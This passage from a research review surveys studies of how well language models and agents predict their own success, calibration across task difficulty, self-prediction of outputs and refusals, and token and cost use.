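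Estimates of success hardly got better at separating correct from wrong answers until the end. Halfway through, mean AUROC over the 15 combinations of model and question set was at most 0.60, both for stated confidence and for several measures based on token probabilities. It was still below 0.70 after 90 percent of the steps. At the last step, the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.85. Final confidence was 15 points higher than the average over the first 70 percent of the attempt when the answer was correct, and 6 points lower when it was wrong.

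The 46-point gap halfway through the work does not necessarily measure overconfidence about the task, because under the main prompt, agents estimated how likely their next action was to bring in relevant information. An agent could correctly give a search a 77 percent chance of finding something useful and still have only a 31 percent chance of answering the question.

Li and colleagues also tried two other ways of asking, with one model on the two browsing sets. In one, the model stated the probability that its current solution path would lead to the right answer just before each tool call. In the other, a separate request showed the model the attempt so far and asked for the same probability. Both methods ranked attempts weakly early on and much better near the end, so the original wording does not explain that pattern. However, both also asked about the current path. An agent may abandon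 that path and succeed by another, so someone deciding whether to let it continue needs its chance of success by any route.

### Why early confidence says little about a search

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to how often agents change direction. In one attempt, an agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 percent over four searches, during which it changed direction twice. The last search led it to the right man, and its confidence rose to 95 percent. Its low ratings were for lines of search it soon gave up. On BrowseComp, 87 percent of attempts included at least one change of direction, and the average was 8.5 per attempt.

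Before the agent's last change of direction, the correlation between confidence and the outcome stayed below 0.15. Five steps after the change, it was between 0.3 and 0.5. This supports the explanation. But the steps after the last change are also nearest the end, when the agent has gathered most of its evidence, so some of the rise would probably happen even if agents never changed direction.

The researchers also tested three of the models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks in which agents change direction less often. Halfway through, AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78, well above the figures for research tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that commands make lasting changes to files, so early mistakes are harder to recover from and early confidence predicts the result better. Another possibility is that agents can see on the command line whether their work runs.

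Low confidence halfway through a search is therefore a poor reason to interrupt it. Among attempts with confidence below 90 percent at that point, 64 percent fail, barely more than the 62 percent of all attempts that fail. Among attempts with confidence below 90 percent at completion, 88 percent fail, and these account for 76 percent of all failures. Consistent with this, restarting after low final confidence gave more accurate answers than having the agent stop and reflect midway, for a comparable number of steps.

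An outside observer may recognize a failing attempt earlier than the agent does. On one model's BrowseComp attempts, a second model watching for signs such as repeated failed searches reached an AUROC of 0.68 halfway, against 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. At completion, the agent's confidence was better, at 0.93 against 0.81. *TRACER* (2026) reports much earlier warnings in dialogue tasks. For two Gemini 2.5 models, its risk score typically crossed the alarm threshold within the first 3 to 13 percent of a failed conversation. But this measure counts only failed conversations, so it does not show how often the alarm went off in successful ones.

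### Why confidence rises in one study and falls in another

The studies' results differ most on how confidence changes during the work. It rose for the Claude Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested, but fell sharply for Claude Opus 4.5 in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment.

| Study | Who gives the estimate | What the estimate is about | Mean confidence during the work | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
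| Barkan and colleagues | The agent, in its own conversation | Success on the task | Rose for Sonnet models; fell substantially only for GPT-4o | Improved for most OpenAI models; rose then fell for Sonnet models |
| Kaddour and colleagues | A fresh copy that cannot run code | The agent's success on the task | Fell for all three models | No better after the work than before |
| Li and colleagues | The agent, at each step | The next action or the current path | Lower at the end than halfway | Weak until the last step, then strong |

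Khullar and colleagues found that a model tends to rate its own work more generously in the same conversation than in a fresh one, which could explain some of this difference. But the two coding studies also used different models, tasks, prompts and measures of progress. Barkan and colleagues counted tool calls, while Kaddour and colleagues used the share of the attempt's total steps, which is known only after the attempt ends. A direct test would have the agent and a fresh copy estimate the chance of success at the same points in the same attempts.

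### A hard task or a failing attempt

AUROC can rise because an agent learns that a task is hard or because it learns that this particular attempt is going wrong, and the difference matters to users. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily the usual AUROC mixes up the two. In its example, an agent solves one task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that scores each attempt with its task's failure rate reaches an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts, even though it can't distinguish the attempts that will fail from those that will succeed within either task.

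The ordinary AUROC compares pairs of attempts, and in their data from repeated attempts, more than 99.9 percent of those pairs came from different tasks or different models. When they compared only attempts by the same model at the same task, early predictions had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.55. They calculate that stopping unpromising attempts early saves resources only once this score reaches roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Training alone may not raise it that far, since the agent trained in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* learned to predict which tasks it would fail but not which attempts at the same task.

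Barkan et al. and Kaddour et al. scored one attempt per task for each model, so their figures cannot separate the two. Li et al. ran eight attempts per question, which allows a partial check. They sorted one model's BrowseComp questions by how many attempts succeeded. On questions with three to five successes, which are near the limit of that model's ability, AUROC was 0.54 just before the last change of direction and 0.82 five steps after it.

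Even a forecaster that knew each question's pass rate, but nothing about the attempt, could reach an AUROC of only about 0.63 on such a narrow band of pass rates, so the low starting figure is not a sign of poor self-knowledge. The later figure, measured once the agent had settled on an answer, is well above that, so the agent's confidence must have reflected something about how the attempt had gone.

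## On which tasks, from easy to impossible, are the predictions worst?

Models' predictions are usually furthest off on tasks they almost never solve, where they are heavily overconfident. On tasks they nearly always solve, their predictions are roughly right or a little too cautious, and the errors on tasks of medium difficulty fall in between. Error therefore seems to rise steadily with difficulty rather than peak at the limit of the models' ability. But the evidence is indirect, because none of the main studies breaks down forecast errors by how often the model itself solves each task.

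### Hard for whom?

A task's difficulty can mean how often people solve it or how often a particular model does. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) measures the two separately. It ranks questions by difficulty for people much as chess ratings rank players, and it measures difficulty for a model by the model's expected success rate. Only the model's success rate shows where the limit of its ability is.

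A test's average difficulty can differ a great deal from its difficulty for a particular model. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* tested 11 models on 86 logic questions from the American law school admission test. Average accuracy was 58.6 percent, but no model scored near that. Four models, including OpenAI's o3, got 95 to 97 percent right, and the other seven, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, got 29 to 45 percent. Those seven still stated a mean confidence of between 64 and 90 percent.

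A low overall success rate on a benchmark does not mean that its tasks are at the frontier. A model that solves 5 percent of the tasks may be certain to fail almost all of them, so hardly any would be frontier tasks. Success rates closer to 50 percent do not necessarily mean that the tasks are at the frontier either, as GPT-5's results on METR's tasks showed.

Finding the tasks at the limit of a model's ability takes repeated attempts by that model. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) did this for questions that came with varying amounts of evidence. It sampled ten answers per question from each model and scored each model's forecasts only against its own success rates. On two of its question sets, those rates differed widely between models.

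### Forecasts for command-line tasks

*Blind Spots* comes closest to providing the data this question needs, because it estimated each model's chance of success on each task from up to 32 of that model's own attempts. It tested GLM-5.2, a large open model, and two models with 9 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, which is built on Qwen3.5-9B. The tasks came from TBLite, which has 100, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 and is harder for all three models.

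| Model | TBLite: success rate | Overconfidence | Brier score | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success rate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | +13 points | 0.21 | 62.3% | +15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | +22 points | 0.30 | 31.5% | +24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | +38 points | 0.40 | 21.6% | +41 points |

The researchers scored the forecasts against the outcomes of single attempts, so the Brier scores include unavoidable chance. Even so, all three models scored worse than they would have by forecasting their overall TBLite success rate for every task, which would have given 0.20 for GLM-5.2, 0.25 for Tmax-9B and 0.24 for Qwen3.5-9B. Lowering each model's forecasts by its average overconfidence would bring the scores to about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26, still no real improvement on the constant forecasts. The models may have ranked the tasks better than this suggests, because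 forecasts that vary too widely worsen the Brier score, which can cancel the gain from good ranking.

All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder set by almost as much as their success rates fell. Tmax-9B's mean forecast, for example, fell by about 22 points while its success rate fell by 24. The models were already overconfident on the first set, and their overconfidence grew by only 2 or 3 points on the harder one.

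The paper does not break down forecast error by pass rate. It shows the distribution of pass rates and reports average forecasts, with two tasks as illustrations. On a task about token authentication, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88 percent chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts (81 percent), and Qwen3.5-9B never did. On a task about registering a machine-learning model, Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18 percent and solved it once in 32 attempts. Its forecast was therefore low for one task it almost always failed and far too high for another it always failed, but two examples are too few to show which is typical.

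The averages imply that the models were also overconfident, on average, about tasks they solved at least once. Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts on 15 of the 100 TBLite tasks. Even if it had stated 100 percent confidence on each, those tasks would account for only 15 of its 38 points of overconfidence. The remaining 23 points must come from the other 85 tasks, so it was overconfident on those by at least 27 points on average. The same calculation gives at least 7 points for Tmax-9B and 5 for GLM-5.2.

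### Confidence that responds too little to difficulty

In LifeEval, models guess a person's age at death to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. This gives a cleaner measure of difficulty, because the researchers set the margin themselves and know the true probability that each guess is right. The models' confidence was about 25 points too high at the one-year margin (34.2 percent, against a true probability of 9.6 percent) and about 12 points too low at the 20-year margin.

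The paper shows the two middle margins, 5 and 10 years, only in a chart, but the overall averages allow a rough estimate. If each margin had about the same number of questions, the true probability at these two margins averaged about 56 percent and the stated probability about 64 percent. The average error is +25 points at the hardest margin, −12 at the easiest and, by this estimate, about +8 in the middle. The average error is therefore smallest in the middle, where a hump would have the largest, though averages can hide errors that cancel out.

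The models differed in how much their confidence fell as questions got harder. The researchers fitted a line to each model's overconfidence against question difficulty, defined as one minus the best achievable probability. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as it should, and a slope of 1 means that it does not fall at all. The slope was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, and it averaged 0.73 for the six ordinary chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models.

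Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory. LifeEval's true probabilities come from public tables, and more than 70 percent of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two models with the lowest slopes (0.05 and 0.09), showed strong evidence that the model had memorized specific values in them. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed almost no such evidence, and their slopes were still only 0.18 and 0.33. The hard-easy effect also remained when the researchers kept only the responses with no sign of the tables.

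LifeEval probably overstates how well models predict their own success, since each question states the margin, and guessing an age to within a year is obviously harder than guessing it to within twenty. The difficulty of an exam question or a software repair is less obvious. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested three models from 2024 on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. These levels weren't based on the models' performance, but the paper also gives each model's accuracy in each group, so the groups can be sorted by how hard they were for that model, as the table does for GPT-4o.

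| Question group | Accuracy | Calibration error, confidence stated with the answer | Calibration error, estimated without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 96% | 4 points | 4 points |
| High-school biology | 95% | 3 points | 6 points |
| High-school chemistry | 79% | 13 points | 10 points |
| High-school physics | 72% | 21 points | 15 points |
| Expert biology | 69% | 20 points | 10 points |
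| College physics | 67% | 25 points | 17 points |
| College chemistry | 59% | 31 points | 21 points |
| Expert physics | 43% | 43 points | 21 points |
| Expert chemistry | 35% | 49 points | 16 points |

When GPT-4o stated its confidence along with its answer, its calibration error rose almost steadily as its accuracy fell. The error matched the official difficulty levels less closely. For example, GPT-4o was more accurate on expert biology than on college physics, and its calibration error was smaller in biology. The other two models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, showed the same pattern. If all of Llama's error was overconfidence, its mean confidence fell only from about 92 to 81 percent while its accuracy fell from 90 to 31 percent. Each question had four options, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 25 percent.

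For the last column, Xu and colleagues asked the model how many of ten questions it could get right, without answering them. This in-advance estimate reduced the error on hard questions by more than half. Part of the improvement comes from asking for a count. When GPT-4o answered ten expert chemistry questions and then estimated its score, its error was 31 points, compared with 49 when it gave a confidence for each answer and 16 when it estimated its score in advance. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the in-advance estimate was too low. GPT-4o estimated that it would get 25 percent of 100 questions right and got 36 percent, whereas it stated 87 percent when it gave its confidence with each answer.

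*Beyond Confidence* (2026), a larger comparison, found the same increase in overconfidence. It turned 12 models' ratings of their own ability into estimates of success and compared them with accuracy on a standard and a hard set of questions. The estimates were too high by an average of 14 points on the standard set and 39 on the hard one, and the gap was wider on the hard set for every model. Estimates based on how much effort a question would take were about right on the standard set and 13 points too high on the hard set. Again, "hard" describes the set, not each model's chance of answering a given question correctly.

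### People and models on the same tasks

Xu and colleagues conclude that models' confidence is less sensitive to difficulty than people's. GPT-4o came closest to the human pattern when asked in advance how many questions it would get right, but its confidence still varied less with difficulty. Xu and colleagues took the human figures from Moore and Healy's 2008 paper but could not obtain its questions, so the people and the models answered different ones.

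*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people and chatbots directly. In one experiment, 164 people and two chatbots played a version of Pictionary, guessing what hand-drawn sketches showed. Each chatbot played 30 times. After five practice sketches with feedback, players predicted how many of the next 20 they would get right, and they estimated their score again at the end.

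| Player | Correct out of 20 | Predicted beforehand | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

ChatGPT's forecasts before the game were as accurate as people's on average, and in a single game they were typically off by less (1.5 sketches, compared with 3.0). Gemini got about one sketch in 20 right but predicted it would get half right. At that success rate, it would have failed all five practice sketches in nearly four out of five games, but its forecasts hardly reflected this. Playing the game made people's estimates more accurate and both chatbots' estimates less accurate.

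In two other experiments, people and chatbots predicted the winners of American football games and of the Oscars, then estimated how many of their predictions would come true. Both tasks were moderately difficult for the chatbots, which got between 57 and 68 percent right and estimated their scores fairly accurately. ChatGPT expected 67 percent of its football predictions to be right, and 66 percent were. The largest error was 9 points, by Google's Bard on football. So in these experiments, the huge error occurred on the one task that was almost impossible for the model. This is only one task and one model, though, and Cash and colleagues measured success by the average score on a task, not by repeated attempts at each item.

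The Pictionary data also show that the words people found hard were a better guide to which words were hard for ChatGPT than for Gemini. The correlation between people's accuracy on each word and the model's was 0.87 for ChatGPT but only 0.52 for Gemini. Sorting tasks by how well people do on them would therefore have identified the limit of ChatGPT's ability fairly well and Gemini's poorly.

Skilled people may do better than the volunteers in these experiments. In *GRACE* (2025), each question gets easier as more clues appear. Top human teams were more accurate and better calibrated than the models, even as the difficulty changed.

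### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions on which all the leading models scored low when it appeared in January 2025. Models give a confidence from 0 to 100 percent with each answer, so the test measures confidence in a finished answer rather than a forecast of success. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reports that every model had high calibration error and that wrong answers were often given with high confidence.

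The test uses a version of calibration error that penalises large gaps more heavily than the average used elsewhere. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in theoretical computer science, borrows it and gives the formula. The evaluator sorts N answers into bins by confidence and takes

√( Σ (n/N) × (accuracy − mean confidence)² ),

where n is the number of answers in a bin and the sum runs over the bins. If half the answers have no gap and the other half have a gap of 60 points, this gives 42 points, while the ordinary average gives 30.

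In September 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reported an error above 70 percent for most models. Some of that error may come from the exam itself. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues checked all 2,500 questions and could certify only 668 without changes. They repaired another 1,143 and classed the other 689 as uncertain. Eight models gained 7 to 10 points of accuracy on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the original problem or official answer was wrong. They also found that a model's confidence was strongly associated with errors in the problem or the official answer. When the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly and confidently counts as overconfident. Such questions also look impossible for every model, so ranking questions by pass rate places them at the hard end, where they exaggerate the error.

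Humanity's Last Exam is therefore evidence about tasks beyond the models' ability, because most of its questions were well out of reach when models solved only a few percent of them. As scores rise, some questions must move to the limit of the models' ability and others well within it, but a single score and a single calibration error can't show how many questions are of each kind or how confident the models were on each.

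### A steady rise, and where it might break down

Confidence that barely changes with difficulty is enough to produce the steady rise in error. Xu and colleagues found much the same pattern when models stated their confidence with their answers. Yang and colleagues did too. In their measurements, the excess error of gpt-oss-20b was ten times as large on a question set it almost never solves as on one it almost always solves.

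Even if errors are larger on hopeless tasks, predictions can still be badly wrong at the limit of a model's ability. A model that states an 85 percent chance of success on a task with even odds is 35 points off, which is a serious error for anyone relying on the number.

At least one current model still states nearly the same high confidence for almost every answer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents on question answering and reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100 percent, while Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely. The models were rating finished answers, and forecasts made in advance might vary more.

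The steady rise in error with difficulty should break down when a model can identify hopeless tasks. Its error on the hardest tasks would then shrink, and the largest errors could be on tasks at the limit of its ability. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models, gives some evidence of this. It includes questions whose answers nobody could know. The models identified their answers as guesses and stated 25 percent confidence, the lowest value the test expects. They were right far more often than that, so they were underconfident on these questions.

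The in-advance counts from Xu and colleagues give a second, weaker sign that error peaks at middle difficulty. GPT-4o's error was largest, at 21 points, in the two groups where its accuracy was about 41 and 57 percent, and fell to 16 points in the group where its accuracy was lowest. But Claude 3 Sonnet had its smallest error, 2 points, in a group where it got 51 percent right, and Llama 3 70B showed no clear pattern. Most groups had only a hundred or two questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

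The groups in these studies also mix frontier questions with others, so a peak in prediction error on true frontier tasks could disappear in the average. The data behind *Blind Spots* could settle whether such a peak exists for three models without a new experiment. They include up to 32 attempts at each of 189 tasks and a forecast for each task, enough to sort the tasks by difficulty using some attempts and score the forecasts using others.

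## Can models predict other properties of their own outputs?

To predict its own success, a model has to judge both what it will do and whether that will be good enough. Researchers can remove the second judgement by asking the model to predict something that needs no grading, such as the first word of its reply or whether it will refuse a request. *Self-prediction* is a model's forecast of some property of its own output.

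A researcher shows the model a prompt and asks how it would respond, then sends it the same prompt in a fresh conversation and compares the prediction with the actual response. The accuracy of these predictions means little without a baseline. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, give the example of a model whose answers change on 5 percent of items when someone edits the prompt. Always predicting "no change" would be right 95 percent of the time and require no self-knowledge.

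### Can a different model predict it just as well?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, for example whether a reply would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They compared each model with a more demanding baseline, a different model trained on the same records of the first model's behaviour. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match. They took this as evidence that a model has information about itself that an observer lacks. The method worked on simple tasks but failed on complex ones and on questions unlike those in training.

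A model could predict its own outputs better than another model can without any view of its own workings, because it has the same habits as the model it is predicting. If someone asks which of two options it would choose, it can choose one and report the choice as a forecast. Another model has to learn those habits from examples and suppress its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* discusses this objection, and Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested it in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They found that what a model said about sentences matched its own internal probabilities no better than it matched those of a nearly identical model. A user who only wants an accurate forecast may not care whether the model examined its own workings to make it, so the accuracy of the forecasts also matters.

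### Associations, refusals and difficulty

Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, ran three tests on 15 models, without training them for the purpose.

In the association test, each model listed five words it associated with a target word from the party game Taboo. In a separate session, it was given a set of candidate words and had to identify which had been on its list. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, at 63 percent. The paper's 50 percent baseline for guessing is too low, because most of the candidates were not on the models' lists and answering "no" every time would have scored higher. The models instead identified far too many of the words as their own.

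For the refusal test, the researchers used about 1,000 questions, some harmless and some about crime or other dangerous subjects. Each model predicted whether it would answer a question, then received the question, and in a third session judged whether its reply had answered it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted correctly 32 percent of the time. With two options, a score that low means either that its errors ran consistently in one direction or that many replies were in the wrong format, which also counted as errors. Nearly all the models erred mostly by predicting that they would refuse questions they then answered. Ezra and colleagues call this excessive compliance, but the models could equally be overestimating how strict they are.

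The difficulty test used questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Each model sorted groups of four questions, shown with their correct answers, from easiest to hardest for itself. In the true order, questions the model answered correctly came before those it got wrong, and ties were broken by the number of tokens it used. The larger models put about 70 percent of pairs in the right order and the smaller ones about 60 percent. Guessing would get 50 percent right.

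This test mostly measured how well models predict length. The models with reasoning answered 88 percent of the questions correctly. At that rate, both answers are right or both are wrong in about four pairs out of five, and only the token count can separate them. The questions also came from ten subjects, and a model needs little self-knowledge to guess that formal logic will take more working than geography. Reasoning did not help. Models with it averaged 68.3 percent on the test, and comparable models without it averaged 68.7 percent.

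Self-prediction improved somewhat with general ability across the 15 models, with large exceptions. The correlation between general ability and average score over the three tests was 0.59, which is unlikely to be chance with 15 models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable model by Ezra and colleagues' estimate, averaged 50 percent, while the much weaker Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 58 percent. They conclude that larger or more capable models are not consistently better at self-prediction.

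The researchers also asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong, with the correct answer and a reason. Nearly all the models wrote factual questions and then answered them correctly. One small Llama model wrote "What is the capital of France?" and explained that it might choose Berlin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for the exact value of the gravitational constant because precise digits are hard to recall, but it answered correctly. Picking an MMLU question at random would have worked better, since even the reasoning models got about 12 percent of those wrong.

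A model asked for a question that it would fail in a fresh session could multiply two large primes, give only the product, and ask for a certain digit of each prime, which the fresh session could not easily work out. None of the models proposed anything like this. Their explanations described general weaknesses of language models, such as poor recall of exact figures, and did not identify a question that they themselves would fail.

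### The next few words and the later conclusion

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict a particular word of a reply they had not yet written. The prompts were open-ended requests, mostly for creative writing, and the models had to answer without reasoning first, so they could not draft the reply. The main text describes predicting any word up to the tenth, but the appendix lists tests of only the first, second and third. At temperature 0, the share of exact matches ranged from 38 percent for Hermes 4 405B to 60 percent for Llama 3.3 70B.

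Those figures are hard to interpret because many replies begin with the same few words, and the paper gives no score for a predictor that always answers "The". Its baseline is other models' predictions. Across all the tasks in the benchmark, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). *Looking Inward* uses the same kind of evidence, so the objection about similarity applies to both. The models had no extra training here, which removes one complication, but a model could still make its prediction by starting its reply and reporting the first word.

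Naphade and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to use a randomly assigned word as the first or second word of each answer. They then asked it questions that had never appeared in training, such as "What will my first word likely be?", and found that it had learned to name the assigned words. Ordinary training on answers can therefore change a model's predictions of those answers, even if the model isn't trained to predict itself.

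In another test, models predicted what they would conclude if they reasoned about a question. The researchers first had each model reason step by step ten times about ethical dilemmas with two options, and averaged the probabilities it gave to each option. They then asked the model, without reasoning, to predict what its future self would conclude and, for comparison, to answer directly. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned conclusions than its direct answers were.

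Naphade and colleagues say this "definitively shows" that models have access to their own long-term behaviour, which is too strong. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and heavily penalises confident errors. If a model's reasoned probability for one option is 70 percent and its direct answer is 95 percent, the divergence is 0.32. A forecast of 50 percent, which requires no knowledge of the model or the dilemma, scores 0.08. Asking a model to predict its future self may simply make it hedge, and we can't rule that out without a constant forecast for comparison.

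Their account of the mechanism is also evidence against self-knowledge. In Qwen3-32B, the prompt that asked for a forecast spread the model's attention more evenly over the text than the direct question did, and copying that attention pattern into the direct run reproduced about 24 percent of the difference between the two answers. The researchers conjecture that wider attention makes the model analyze the dilemma more carefully. If so, the model may predict its reasoned conclusion by answering the dilemma better, without any special knowledge of what it will do later.

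### Would an edit to the prompt change the answer?

Zeng and colleagues built their benchmark around questions of this kind and tested 18 models on nine types, covering school maths, Python functions, requests that might be unsafe, and questions about social stereotypes. A model's *skill* is its score minus that of the best simple rule, such as always giving the most common answer or always stating the average rate. Skill ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means the model did no better than the rule. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill, at 0.147, and Llama-3.1-8B was slightly below zero.

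Even the average skill of 0.147 may overstate how well the models predict their own outputs. Two of the nine question types ask for free text, either a prediction of the whole output or an edit that would change the answer. The baseline for these is zero, so a model that just answers the question and presents the answer as a prediction will show positive skill. Zeng and colleagues note that these two types raise the average substantially.

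In one example, a maths problem gives Grace's weight as 125 pounds and Alex's as two pounds less than four times that, which makes 623 pounds combined. The researchers added a note that Alex's recorded weight "in this dataset" was 497 pounds, one pound less than the correct figure. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten, and Claude Opus 4.7 in three. All three had predicted that they would ignore the note and give the same answer as before.

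The table gives other mistakes by Opus 4.7. Zeng and colleagues chose these examples because they were failures, so the table illustrates the kinds of error but not how common errors are.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Would a request to name variables after loop commands change whether the code uses a loop? | No | Loops in 2 of 5 samples before the request and 5 of 5 after it |
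| How often would its code call one of a list of standard functions? | 92% | 1 of 5 samples |
| Which part of a maths prompt most affects the answer? | An instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation | Removing it changed nothing; removing the request for an answer in hours changed all 5 samples |
| Which added text is most likely to change whether it refuses? | A warning to assume the worst and refuse | No refusals; a demand for a rigid format led to 1 in 5 |

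In the last two rows, the model expected forceful instructions to have the most effect, but a dull detail of the prompt had more. In the maths problem and the second row, the forecasts described the standard solution, but the models did something else. Someone who had studied the prompt closely but never watched the model work would probably make similar errors.

Training improved three open models' average skill at predicting their own behaviour. The researchers built questions from about 100 public datasets, leaving out the four in the test, and labelled them with each model's own behaviour. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on all the question types together. Llama models trained on one type of question often improved on others too, though unevenly. Training only on long simulated conversations,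 where a model had to predict how a judge would score its conduct after an edit, helped Llama and GPT-OSS but made Qwen worse.

The trained models were not consistently the best predictors of their own behaviour. A trained Qwen model could predict how often an edit would change Llama's answer better than a trained Llama model could, although GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B did have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour on the same task. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the predictor's general ability matters at least as much as whose behaviour it is predicting.

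### When a model's own answers are evenly split

For properties other than success, the counterpart of a task at the limit of a model's ability is a prompt on which its answers split about evenly, such as one where half of the programs it writes contain a loop. Even the best possible yes-or-no forecasts of the next answer are wrong most often on such prompts, just as a forecaster who knows the exact chance of success gets the worst expected Brier score when that chance is one half. Whether models also estimate the split less accurately when it is even is a separate question.

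None of these three benchmarks answers this question. Ezra and colleagues ran each model once per question. Naphade and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for the word predictions, which hides how close the model came to a different word. They repeated the ethical dilemmas, but kept only those on which three judge models disagreed strongly. This filter removes any dilemma on which all three judges gave each option 50 percent, because the judges agree. Even if the three judges had given one option 80, 50 and 20 percent, they would not have disagreed enough for the dilemma to be kept.

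Zeng and colleagues' benchmark could answer this question. For some of its questions, a model states a rate and is scored by the squared gap between the stated and measured rates. This is the excess error applied to behaviour. However, to save money, they drew only one sample per prompt when ranking 18 models, so every measured rate was 0 or 100 percent. With more samples per prompt, a researcher could use the same split-half design as for success chances.

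That experiment would need to avoid two problems in how the benchmark defines a change. For some questions, the benchmark counts a change if the most common answer differs before and after the edit. In the first row of the table, two of five samples had loops before the edit. If the true rate was 40 percent, a second batch of five would have had loops in most of its samples about a third of the time, even without an edit. Other questions use the share of before-and-after pairs that disagree. A model that gives each of two answers half the time will give different answers in half of those pairs even if the edit does nothing, so a forecast of no effect would look 50 points too low. Both problems are worst at even splits, where they would create the cluster of errors that the researcher was looking for.

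### Forecasts of tokens and cost

Agents also predict how much work a task will take. An agent rereads its whole history at each step, so a single software repair can use millions of input tokens, and companies usually charge by the token. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In separate runs, the same agents had to estimate their token use without attempting the repair, though they could inspect the code and run commands.

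The highest correlation between estimated and actual token use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which accounts for about 15 percent of the variation between tasks. Input tokens were harder to predict than output tokens for every model except Kimi K2. All eight models underestimated both, and their input estimates stayed low even when actual input use ran into the millions of tokens.

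Some of this error is unavoidable. On the same task, an agent's most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and some runs used 30 times as many tokens as others. The most expensive tasks also varied most in cost from run to run. But chance would make some estimates too high and others too low, so it does not explain why nearly all were too low. The bias resembles overconfidence about success. The two may share a cause, since an agent that expects a repair to go smoothly will expect it to be both cheap and correct.

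Human experts had rated how long each repair would take a professional developer, and those ratings had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the number of tokens the agents used, which Bai and colleagues call weak. This figure is not directly comparable with the one for the agents' own predictions, because the two come from different formulas and rank correlation usually gives a lower number for the same strength of relationship. It is therefore far from clear that the agents predicted their own token use any better than people who had never seen them work.

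Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether models could forecast, partway through a task, the resources they would need to finish it. They recorded complete runs by five models, then replayed each run up to every turn and asked the same model to give a range for the remaining resources or say that it could not finish. Because the forecasts were made after the runs, the resources used for forecasting did not count toward the task. The tasks were software repairs, web-style searches, a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban and a simulated warehouse.

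In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On successful software repairs, the true cost fell inside the predicted range 44 percent of the time for GPT-5.2 Instant, 30 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, which completed the most repairs, and 6.5 percent for Qwen3-235B.

The models were slow to recognise failure. On runs that failed, they still rated the task as feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget, and did not reliably predict failure until the last fifth. In the search tasks, three of the five models never correctly identified a failing run. In the warehouse, the researchers made half the targets reachable and half unreachable. At the first turn, Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same as a forecaster who always gives the same answer. All five models did better than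 that when Lin and colleagues included later turns.

The warehouse experiment also included a simple baseline that projects the average spending per turn over the remaining turns. The models usually beat it at forecasting their use of storage space, especially early on, but often did no better on money. The time budget was in simulated weeks, so the experiment did not test whether an agent can forecast its own running time, which *AgentTime* studies.

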